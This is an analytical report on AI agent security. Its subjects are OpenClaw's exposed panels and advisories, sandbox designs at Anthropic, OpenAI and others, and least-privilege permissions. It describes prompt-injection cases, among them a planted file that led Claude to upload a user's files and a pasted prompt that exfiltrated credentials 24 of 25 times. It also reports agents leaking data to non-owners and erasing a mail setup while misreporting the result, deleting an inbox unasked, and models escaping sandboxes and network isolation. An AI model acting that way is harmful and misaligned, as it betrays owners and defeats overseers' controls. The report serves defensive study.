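Security companies then began to count exposed OpenClaw instances. Censys searched the internet for pages with the panel's title for *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and Cruz made a separate count for Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported figures from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. CyberDesserts (2026) ran a new search of Censys data in March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, and Sabin (2026) reported a figure from Censys's annual survey in *Companies are building with AI*.

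| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Where the figure appeared | Reachable installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Censys | 21,639, up from about 1,000 within a week |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
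| About July | Censys | Sabin | More than 54,000 |

CyberDesserts takes the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 as a sign that the warnings worked, but the two figures come from different companies' scans. The higher figure was also a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, which looks more like a change in the scanning than ninety thousand new installations within a day. The figures from Censys data alone roughly tripled between January and March, then fell by about a seventh. Even those aren't strictly comparable, because the January search used the project's two old names and would have missed panels already labelled OpenClaw. The total in Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) matches none of the others. Tens of thousands of panels were reachable for months, but the trend is uncertain.

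Censys found that most of the reachable panels still required a token before a visitor could do anything, and Sabin notes that the later survey doesn't establish whether attackers could exploit the panels. SecurityScorecard classed 63 per cent of the installations it observed as vulnerable and correlated 549 with earlier breach activity. Those 549, about 1.4 per cent of the 40,214, are the closest any of the counts comes to measuring loss, but the correlation doesn't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches or was even installed at the time.

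The long-established remedy is to keep administrative pages off the public internet and require a login to reach them. OpenClaw's local-only default was already close to this, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but many people ran it on rented cloud servers and exposed it to the internet anyway. Constantinescu reports that SecurityScorecard nevertheless blames "convenience-first defaults", and Cruz found it "remarkably easy" to deploy an exposed installation. The disagreement matters for the security-first case because, if tens of thousands of people overrode a safe default, shipping safe defaults earlier would have prevented less than supporters of that case hope. Software that refused to run on a public address without a login would have prevented more than a safe default.

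Closing the panel also leaves much of the risk in place, because the agent can still read a planted email. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes the port drops out of the count, but the agent keeps the same permissions and may share a machine with a database.

### OpenClaw's flaws and their common causes

The software behind the panels had many flaws of its own. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April, a total that roughly matches Steinberger's count of published advisories. They classified the advisories by the part of the system at fault and mapped each part to the stages of an attack. They also compared the code before and after the fix in representative cases.

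The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February, and another 150 came by the end of the month and 247 more by mid-April. Just over half concerned the Gateway (121) or the code that receives messages from chat services (119), and another 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run without approval. Broadly, attackers could have posed as approved senders, slipped commands past the filter, or stolen the token that controls the Gateway.

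Suwansathit and colleagues argue that these flaws have a few structural causes, one of which is that the developers wrote each part as though its input came from trusted and cooperative sources. For example, if an owner allowed messages only from "alice", OpenClaw's code for one chat service compared that entry with the sender's display name, which any user could change to "alice". Thirteen advisories record the same kind of mistake on different services, because each connection had its own code for checking senders. The Telegram code had an automated test confirming that a sender could get in by username. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to confirm that such messages were blocked.

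A related cause is that each component checked trust separately, and no single checkpoint covered a request from beginning to end. Three flaws, none of them rated critical, could together have let an attacker go from influencing the model's output to running programs on the owner's machine. Each repair blocked one step of that attack. The study also found that OpenClaw had no dedicated policy for what a skill may pass to the model. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that people were still finding malicious skills in June.

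Li and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis by reasoning about the design, and the repair record supports it, though unevenly. Most of the detailed analysis uses the smaller set of advisories available in February, and the later ones mainly add to the totals. There is also no comparison with other software. Any project that grew this quickly and connected to fifteen chat services through separately written code might have repeated its mistakes in the same way, with or without a language model.

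Most of these flaws look like ordinary software faults. Only 11 of the 470 concerned the text that reaches the model, which is where prompt injection happens. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that the repairs to the chat connections mostly removed code and needed no new techniques, and that the correct approach was available when the developers wrote the original code. A competent review of access control could probably have caught many of the flaws before January.

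Prompt injection's 2 per cent share of the advisories doesn't measure its share of the danger, because people file advisories about mistakes that a developer can correct, and a model obeying a planted sentence isn't that kind of mistake. The study also covers only what attackers could have done with each flaw, not whether any of them did it.

### Agents that gave away or destroyed data

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures in how agents use the access they already have. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, and the models were Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks of attacks led to at least ten significant security breaches.

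In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agent called Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash supplied the contents of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided everything, including the number and bank and medical details. The researchers had made up those details for the test.

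Sandboxing and ordinary web security would not have stopped this. The agents were already running in isolated machines, the data left through channels they were supposed to use, and nobody stole a password or exploited a coding error. The agents needed either a rule, enforced outside the model, that only the owner can request the owner's mail, or a requirement that the owner approve each disclosure.

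Ash also did the best-documented damage to an owner's own setup. A researcher had emailed Ash a fictional password in confidence and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email and, after much prodding, proposed resetting the whole account. The researcher agreed twice, and Ash erased its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash had asked the researcher for confirmation instead of the owner. Requiring the owner's approval or giving Ash a tool that could delete only one message would have prevented the damage.

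The owner in that laboratory case lost some time. Briefly's *DIY AI bot farm OpenClaw is a security 'dumpster fire'* reproduces an early news report from outside the laboratory, which described a wave of malware and "some shocking bills" for users. An agent can run up a bill without any attacker, and a spending limit at the model vendor would cap it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists file deletion and irreversible actions without confirmation as threats, but these are scenarios rather than recorded events. Harmful misoperation, as Li and colleagues call it, is plausible, and the laboratory produced a clear example, but these sources don't show how common it is among ordinary users.

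Steinberger's complaint about the researchers' setup is partly right. Shapira and colleagues confirm that they placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, and a Discord server full of strangers is outside the single-owner use that OpenClaw documents. In other respects their setup was safer than a default installation, which also runs commands without approval and can reach every file on a personal computer. They say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They were also testing early software whose scheduled tasks often failed to run, using models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The study shows that such failures can happen in a live setting, and that five other kinds of attack or suspicious request didn't succeed, but an owner can't use it to calculate a risk.

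### How quickly public scrutiny worked

Defenders reply that public use exposed these flaws and that developers then fixed them quickly. Good evidence supports part of this. Moltbook closed its database within three hours of Wiz's report, and OpenClaw's maintainers worked through hundreds of advisories in a few months. The software also seems to have improved. In the period that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, the Gateway alone had seven critical flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, none of them critical, and that by September the project had fixed all those that required action.

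Public code deserves more credit than public use for exposing OpenClaw's flaws. Fort says in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's AI system found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks, and that very few of OpenClaw's millions of users were checking its security. His company has an interest in saying so, but such an audit doesn't require millions of users, and someone could have done it in December. At that point, though, nobody had much reason to audit an obscure weekend project, and the auditors came because it became popular. An earlier audit would have needed someone to pay for it or insist on it.

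Repairs also took time to reach users. The second wave of advisories arrived while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first. Rao found in *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care* that only 22 per cent of exposed panels carried the OpenClaw name, while the rest still showed one of the names the project had dropped by 30 January. Panels with an old name were probably running old software that lacked the later repairs.

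The same kinds of mistake also kept recurring. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three separate ways to bypass the command filter. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text. In April, the security company Cyera disclosed four more flaws, which have since been patched. Clawspiral describes one as another gap between the command that OpenClaw checks and the command that the computer runs. The Trail of Bits audit still found cases where the software checked one thing and then acted on another, and cases where permissions were lost as a request passed through several steps. The flaws in the audit were less severe, but the maintainers' automatic rules against repeated mistakes hadn't ended the pattern.

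On this evidence, open scrutiny makes an agent platform safer and can do so within months. It did little for people who connected in January and didn't update. Earlier security work, using mostly ordinary methods, would have removed many of the exposures they faced. It is still unknown whether that would have prevented much actual loss.

### The incident data that would settle the question

The first step would be to count confirmed losses and record the amount, the cause, and whether the owner or somebody else bore each one. The cause matters because an open panel, a missing update, a malicious skill, a planted email and an agent's own misreading all require different controls. Suppose investigators confirmed 1,000 losses and found that 800 began with an open panel or a missing update. Logins and automatic updates would then have prevented most of them, and there would be little need for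 special rules about agents. If 800 began with planted text or an agent's mistake, ordinary web security would have helped very little, and the case for building limits into the platform would be strong.

The date of each loss also matters. If a loss came before anyone knew about the flaw, only earlier testing or a tighter design could have prevented it. If it came weeks after a fix was released, the problem was getting the fix installed. To calculate loss rates, researchers would also need the number of installations in use, by version and settings. Scans can't provide that number because they miss every agent that isn't reachable from outside. Victims' reports will also be incomplete, since an agent acts in its owner's name and a theft can look like something the owner did.

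Comparing users who turned the sandbox on with those who left it off would probably overstate the sandbox's benefit, because people who change security settings tend to be careful in other ways. It would be better to compare installations made just before and just after a release that turned the sandbox on by default. OpenClaw's version 2.0 left it off, so that release can't provide the comparison. For now, investigators could start with the 549 installations that SecurityScorecard matched to earlier breaches, and ask their owners what they lost and whether OpenClaw was already running at the time of the breach.

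## Whether sandboxes and network limits hold

Anthropic's policy of connecting agents gradually depends on limits that keep working when the model inside them goes wrong. Much of the case for securing platforms first also depends on these limits, because isolation was the protection OpenClaw could most easily have turned on in January 2026. Whether the limits hold depends partly on the kind of isolation, and at least as much on what developers leave open so the agent can do its job and on how good the model is at finding weaknesses.

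### Five kinds of isolation

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. It does this by making requests known as system calls. Isolation works by limiting the system calls a program can make, or by putting other software between the program and the real kernel.

The lightest method is to limit an ordinary process. The agent's commands run on the same system as everything else, but the kernel blocks them from writing outside a chosen folder or connecting to the network. macOS has a built-in tool for this called Seatbelt, and bubblewrap is a similar tool for Linux. The sandbox starts almost instantly and lets the agent use installed software. It will stop a mistaken command from deleting your photos. But a gap in the rules can let the program out, and because the program still deals directly with the kernel, so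 can a kernel flaw.

A container gives a program its own files, list of running processes and network connections. It doesn't include your photos unless you add them, which is safer than a rule against touching them. However, someone has to install every tool the agent needs in the container. The container also shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who can exploit a kernel flaw can get out.

gVisor reduces that exposure by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. It handles most system calls itself and passes on only a small number, so a flaw in the real kernel is much harder to reach from inside. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't run at all because the substitute lacks a feature they need.

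WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs first designed for web browsers, isolates code differently. Code in this format has no system calls. It can only calculate and call functions that the surrounding software provides, such as one that reads files from a single folder, so developers can list everything a tool is able to do. But they have to build each tool for the format, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from running any command it chooses. WebAssembly may be the tightest option for a small weather tool but unusable for a coding agent, so its place between gVisor and virtual machines is only approximate.

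A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes complete control of it must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs it, to reach the real computer. Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory, and they can hide the agent's activity from an employer's security software. Docker (2026), a company best known for containers, published instructions for running OpenClaw in a smaller, lighter virtual machine. In this setup, a proxy, a program that all network traffic must pass through, adds the user's model key to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds the key and can't leak it.

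All five methods protect what is outside the sandbox, but an agent's most valuable access is often to things its owner has deliberately let in. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in February that OpenClaw had deleted her inbox without instruction. Running the agent in a virtual machine wouldn't have saved the inbox, because the agent was connected to it. The consultancy Thoughtworks says that "there's no magic sandbox where this trade-off disappears", and describes sandboxing as a choice about what you are happy for an agent to access and to lose.

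### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these methods in products for different users. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so it can't damage anything there, but it also can't work on the user's folders. The container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. Most of the security work before launch was standard for an online service, such as configuring networks and controlling how internal services log in to one another.

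Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic put it in a process sandbox built on Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but by default it cannot make network connections. Commands inside those limits need no approval, so permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. However, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command is sandboxed. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

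Another problem is that even a strong sandbox offers no protection until it starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a stranger's settings file could make a command run as soon as the developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the user's answer before processing the folder's settings.

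Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine and keeps passwords outside it, in the host computer's password store. Users can make the folder they share with the agent read-only, or let the agent write to it but not delete from it. Blocking deletion is an easy way to guard against accidental deletion, though an agent that can write may still be able to overwrite files.

Anthropic has since moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop that talks to the model outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors that users install locally, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal impact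 on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the agent's code. That seems right for the code, but the connectors now have the same freedom as any other software the user installs. The virtual machine, the strongest barrier, therefore covers less of the product than "runs in a virtual machine" might suggest.

Outside researchers have also found ways around Claude Cowork's sandbox. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a bypass on Windows. Anthropic doesn't consider it a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Later in July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had shown how Cowork on a Mac could reach files outside its limits, a problem Anthropic had partially mitigated.

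### What an approved address lets through

Cowork's most instructive failure was the leak through an approved address, which involved no escape from the sandbox. The address belonged to Anthropic's service, which had to be on the approved list because Cowork can't run without it. That service also accepts file uploads. The malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only where the data was going.

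Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations. It now assumes that approving an address grants access to every function anyone can reach there. The earlier attack through GitHub also worked because the address used to fetch code can be used to publish it. A useful egress control therefore has to check which function the agent is calling and whose account it is using, as well as the address.

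Anthropic fixed this by restricting which account a request can use. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's software. Anthropic could write this rule because it runs the service and issues the tokens. A platform that connects to thirty outside services would need a rule for each, and would have to revise the rules as the services added functions. Narrow network access therefore takes much more work than it appears to, which is why a short list of allowed addresses can look much safer than it is.

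Network rules matter most when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

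The 96 per cent figure comes from 25 attempts with one prompt, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate for tricks of this kind. The reason for the failure applies more widely. Defences in the model work by detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only the environment can help in such a case, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the transfer whatever the reason for it. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default and denies network access, so protection against this trick would depend mostly on the network rule. A user who had approved a file-sharing site for another project might already have removed that protection.

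### OpenClaw's sandbox and its default

OpenClaw offers a good deal of isolation to users who set it up. Its documentation lists three sandbox modes. "Off" means no sandbox. "Non-main" leaves the owner's main chat on the host machine and sandboxes group chats and other channels. "All" sandboxes every session. The standard container has no network connection, can't change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. Users can instead choose a remote machine, a cloud sandbox or OpenShell, a sandbox system that blocks network access except to listed destinations.

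If a user asks OpenClaw to run a command in a sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of quietly running on the host. OpenClaw checks each shared folder twice, the second time after following any shortcuts inside it, so that a shortcut in an approved folder can't lead to a forbidden one. It also has a list of credential and system folders that a sandbox may never include, and this list can't be turned off. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls sandboxing "not a perfect security boundary", but says it materially limits access "when the model does something dumb".

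Network limits are much weaker for users who leave the sandbox off. In August, OpenClaw added an optional list of approved destinations for commands that run directly on the host, but it covers only programs that send their traffic through the proxy as asked. A program that opens its own connection bypasses the list. OpenClaw acknowledges this and leaves that case to whatever firewall the owner has. The project assumes that data will get out and relies on hiding real passwords from the agent, which does not protect the messages in the user's mailbox.

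The Foundation says it leaves the sandbox off because OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The United Nations University (UNU) partly agrees in an article on deploying OpenClaw in organisations. It argues that a single-user design is correct on that person's own machine but becomes a security failure across an organisation. Companies that want more protection have to configure it themselves or wait for OpenClaw Enterprise, which had not reached version 1.0 when Lin announced it in late September.

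Trusting the operator is a weaker reason to skip the sandbox than it sounds, even at home, because the agent still reads strangers' mail. The "non-main" mode sandboxes group chats because strangers may write there. But if the owner asks the agent in the main chat to summarise the day's mail, a stranger's text enters a session with no sandbox. Steinberger's advice to sandbox agents in group chats applies equally to agents that read an inbox.

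Convenience is probably a better explanation. An agent confined to an empty container with no network can't do most of what people install OpenClaw for. The default sandbox also relies on Docker, which many newcomers don't have, and OpenClaw prioritized simpler installation in version 2.0. The technology site TechSpot noted that the release also added a way to restrict the agent to its workspace folder. OpenClaw could have applied light limits by default on a Mac without asking anyone to install a container system, because macOS already includes the tool that Claude Code's sandbox uses.

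### Hardened alternatives

Other developers have built versions of the same idea around isolation. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs the whole of OpenClaw, unmodified, in a container. The agent can't change its own configuration or the system's programs, and a separate gateway filters its network traffic and its requests to the model. IronClaw is a rewrite in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It runs tools in WebAssembly, where they can access only one workspace folder and approved addresses, but tools provided through an outside server don't get this protection. NanoClaw, which is much smaller than OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers from the start.

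Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, attacked OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. They installed each agent in its own virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean copy before every attack, and monitored the kernel to see whether the forbidden event occurred. Monitoring the kernel is better than relying on the agent's own report, since an agent can wrongly claim success or undo the evidence. They tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and some through a person chatting with the agent, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

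| Target of the attack | Attacks tried | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around files, settings and credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
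| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, because the agents lacked the features those attacks target. IronClaw's score therefore partly reflects its having fewer features.

The sandbox row is the clearest evidence here that isolation works. Attacks succeeded in five of five attempts against OpenClaw and two of fifteen against the other three agents combined. Pirch and colleagues attribute those two successes to minor mistakes. But they tested OpenClaw with its sandbox off, which is the default, and turned Nanobot's on, as Nanobot's documentation recommends. The OpenClaw result therefore doesn't show how well its sandbox works. Rerunning the five attacks in "all" mode would be a quick way to test that.

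Network limits mostly failed. Seven of the eight attempts to send unauthorised messages or fetch arbitrary web pages succeeded, and only NemoClaw blocked the web requests. All four agents could be made to message strangers, because they are supposed to send messages and none of them restricted who could receive one. NemoClaw's wrapper protected the host's files and credentials well, but it couldn't fix the weaknesses of the ordinary OpenClaw running inside it, so attackers could still read one user's conversations from another user's chat. The Foundation would reply that OpenClaw isn't meant to separate users who don't trust one another. That is a fair defence of OpenClaw's intentions, but people who share an agent still risk exposing their conversations to each other.

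The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5 and found that most still worked, some with a reworded prompt. That supports their view that the weaknesses lie in the software around the model. They also argue that an agent should be secure by default, because ordinary users can't be expected to know what each setting implies.

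Commercial agent products can also have weak sandboxes. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests that their team at IBM ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. In both, the testers were able to run their own commands on the servers that hosted the agent, and found that the containers there gave weak isolation. One product's containers placed no limits on outgoing connections and kept data from earlier sessions. The other product's developers had assumed that their existing cloud systems were secure enough because they had safely hosted ordinary applications. Unlike those applications, which do a fixed set of things, an agent writes and runs new code in response to whatever it reads.

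Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products, too few to represent the industry, and don't name them. Still, they needed no new kind of attack, and they recommend established defenses: few privileges, a stripped-down container, kernel restrictions and outgoing connections only to listed destinations. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, since few developers are experts in both agents and isolation. NemoClaw and Docker's virtual machines are steps in that direction.

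### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models under evaluation got past their network isolation and reached another company's systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July, but the test allowed internet access, so it reveals little about whether isolation holds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed evaluations in which their models reached real organisations.

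OpenAI stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one workload at a time. It also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

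The company now requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It has redesigned its networks so that compromising one workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. It is also building automated tests in which its own models continually attack these boundaries.

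Suppose an agent has to pass two barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if both barriers rely on the same service, a flaw in that service can open them at once, and the risk rises to about one in 100. Adding more barriers does little good while they share a weak point.

OpenAI has also stopped relying on sandboxes and network limits alone. It requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A laboratory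 can afford that, but someone running an OpenClaw agent at home has no security team to respond to alerts.

### Bad construction or a limit of isolation itself

One reading of the July incident is that OpenAI built the isolation badly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the entire escalation depended on one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed, which is the sort of mistake a standard security review looks for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

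In Anthropic's record, standard components held and custom ones failed, which supports the same conclusion. Most of the failures in Pirch and colleagues' tests and in the IBM tests were also gaps that known techniques could close. If this reading is right, the security-first side has a practical programme of using proven components, limiting access to what is needed, and then connecting the agent.

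A more worrying reading is that isolation can't be relied on for the strongest models, however well people build it. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. A Linux specialist argues in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that "Containers don't contain", because kernels have flaws and agents have become surprisingly good at combining several weaknesses. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. Standard components have a reassuring record, but it comes mostly from years when the attackers were people, who get tired and cost money. A model can keep trying for days, and thousands of copies can try at once.

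The evidence about warnings and monitors shows that OpenAI could have noticed the escape sooner, but it doesn't settle which of these readings is right, because isolation that depends on monitoring may still be weak. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. That doesn't settle the question either, because it makes an attempt less likely without strengthening the isolation.

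On balance, most of the recorded failures happened because the sandboxes or network limits were badly built. That is probably true of nearly all the failures that matter to people running ordinary agents at home or in an office. For these agents, even an imperfect container blocks many accidents and simple attacks, so leaving it off by default is hard to defend on security grounds. The July incident is different because the models themselves were the attackers, but a single incident in an environment with known design faults can't show what would happen in a well-designed one.

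A direct test could show whether sandboxes and network limits hold. Engineers would build the best isolation they can, with a virtual machine, no shared services, no credentials inside and one narrow outgoing function. They would put the strongest available model in it, with its safeguards off, a large computing budget and a task it can't complete without cheating. They would surround the sandbox with a decoy network that has no physical connection to the internet, so that an escape couldn't harm anyone, and count how many runs reached the decoy. They would also run the model in a copy of the older, flawed design. If it didn't escape from that either, the test would be too weak, and the lack of escapes from the new design would be little evidence that its isolation works.

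After each escape, the engineers would repair the weakness and start again, and they would repeat the process with each new generation of models. If bad construction causes the escapes, they should fall close to zero after a few repairs and stay there when the model gets a bigger budget or a newer model replaces it. If isolation itself is unreliable against such models, each new model or larger budget should lead to new escapes.

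Even a test with no escapes is strong evidence of a low escape rate only if it includes many runs. If none of n independent runs escapes, the true escape rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one escape more than 95 per cent of the time. After 3,000 runs without an escape, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Someone with a single agent and little to lose might accept that risk, but a company that runs a million sessions with the same model would have to allow for up to a thousand escapes, and for the possibility that agents able to communicate would share the first escape method they found.

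## How narrow an agent's permissions can be

A sandbox can keep an agent out of the rest of a computer, but not out of a mailbox that the owner has connected to the agent. The damage the agent can do there depends on its permissions, including whether it may read one conversation or all of them, and whether it may send replies or only draft them. Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do if it is hijacked or misreads its instructions. They can also stop it from finishing its work, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how often this happens.

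### Inherited and delegated authority

Most personal agents inherit their user's authority. You sign in once, and your mail service then treats everything the agent does as if you had done it. Delegated authority, by contrast, covers only certain actions and expires after a set time, and you can withdraw it without changing your password. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Cowork, where the virtual machine gets a token, a kind of temporary pass, for one session. The token carries fewer rights than the user has, and cancelling it leaves the user's own login working.

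A program that inherits broad permissions can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a stranger has no right to see your contacts, but your agent does, and the stranger can email it instructions to send them. The mail service has no basis for rejecting the agent's request, because it comes from your account. If the agent had a credential that didn't cover contacts, the service could reject the request. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies this idea to agents by counting every tool visible to the model as authority the agent holds, whether or not the task needs it.

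Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and thinks the answer may be a mix of the two. For personal errands, a mix is hard to avoid. An airline, for example, will usually change a booking only for the person who made it.

### An agent that reads mail and books travel

Suppose Ana emails you about a two-day meeting in Lyon. You ask your agent to book a train and a hotel for at most €400 and to tell Ana when you'll arrive. An agent that runs on your computer with your logins and saved card could easily have all the access in the second column below, though the errand needs much less.

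| Kind of access | By default | Least the errand needs | If the agent has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The whole mailbox, including password resets | Ana's thread | You type in the dates and address |
| Sending mail | Anyone, at any time | One reply to Ana | You write to Ana yourself |
| Deleting mail | Everything | None | Nothing fails |
| Calendar | Read and change everything | Read two days | It may book over another appointment |
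| Websites | Any site, with your logins | One rail site and one hotel site | It can't look up trains or rooms |
| Payment | Your card, up to its limit | Two purchases, €400 in total, today only | You pay at the checkout |
| Files and shell commands | Whatever you can open or run | None | Nothing fails |

The agent can do this errand without permission to delete anything, use files or run shell commands, and withholding those permissions rules out some of the worst things it could do if hijacked. Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a simpler job, replying to one email. The agent needs that message, its thread and permission to send the reply, and it should ask before it gets anything more.

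Cutting the agent's permissions further starts to make it fail. An agent that can read only Ana's thread will miss a separate message from her assistant moving the meeting to Thursday, and it can't fetch the sign-in code that the rail company sends by email. If it may use only one rail site, it fails when the trains are full, even though you would happily have taken a coach. A hard limit of €400 stops it if €12 in local tax, added at checkout, takes the total over the limit. Software can turn most of these failures into questions for you, but you could lose the last cheap room if it asks while you're asleep.

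Even with the least access, the agent can book the wrong Thursday. But an instruction planted in Ana's thread could do little more than make the agent spend €400 of your money and send Ana an odd email.

### How software enforces narrow permissions

The simplest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to withhold tools. In a read-only session, OpenClaw never offers the model the tools that edit files, so text planted by an attacker can't make the model call them. But withholding one tool doesn't stop an agent from getting the same result with another. OpenClaw warns that an agent denied the writing tool can still change files if it is allowed to run shell commands.

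Limiting how long permissions last also helps. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends tying each token to one task, so that a token issued for reading files in one task doesn't work in the next. OpenClaw does part of this when it runs a session's coding work on a temporary cloud machine, which gets credentials that expire after ten minutes. A stolen token is much less useful if it expires quickly, but the time limit does little about an agent that someone misleads during those ten minutes.

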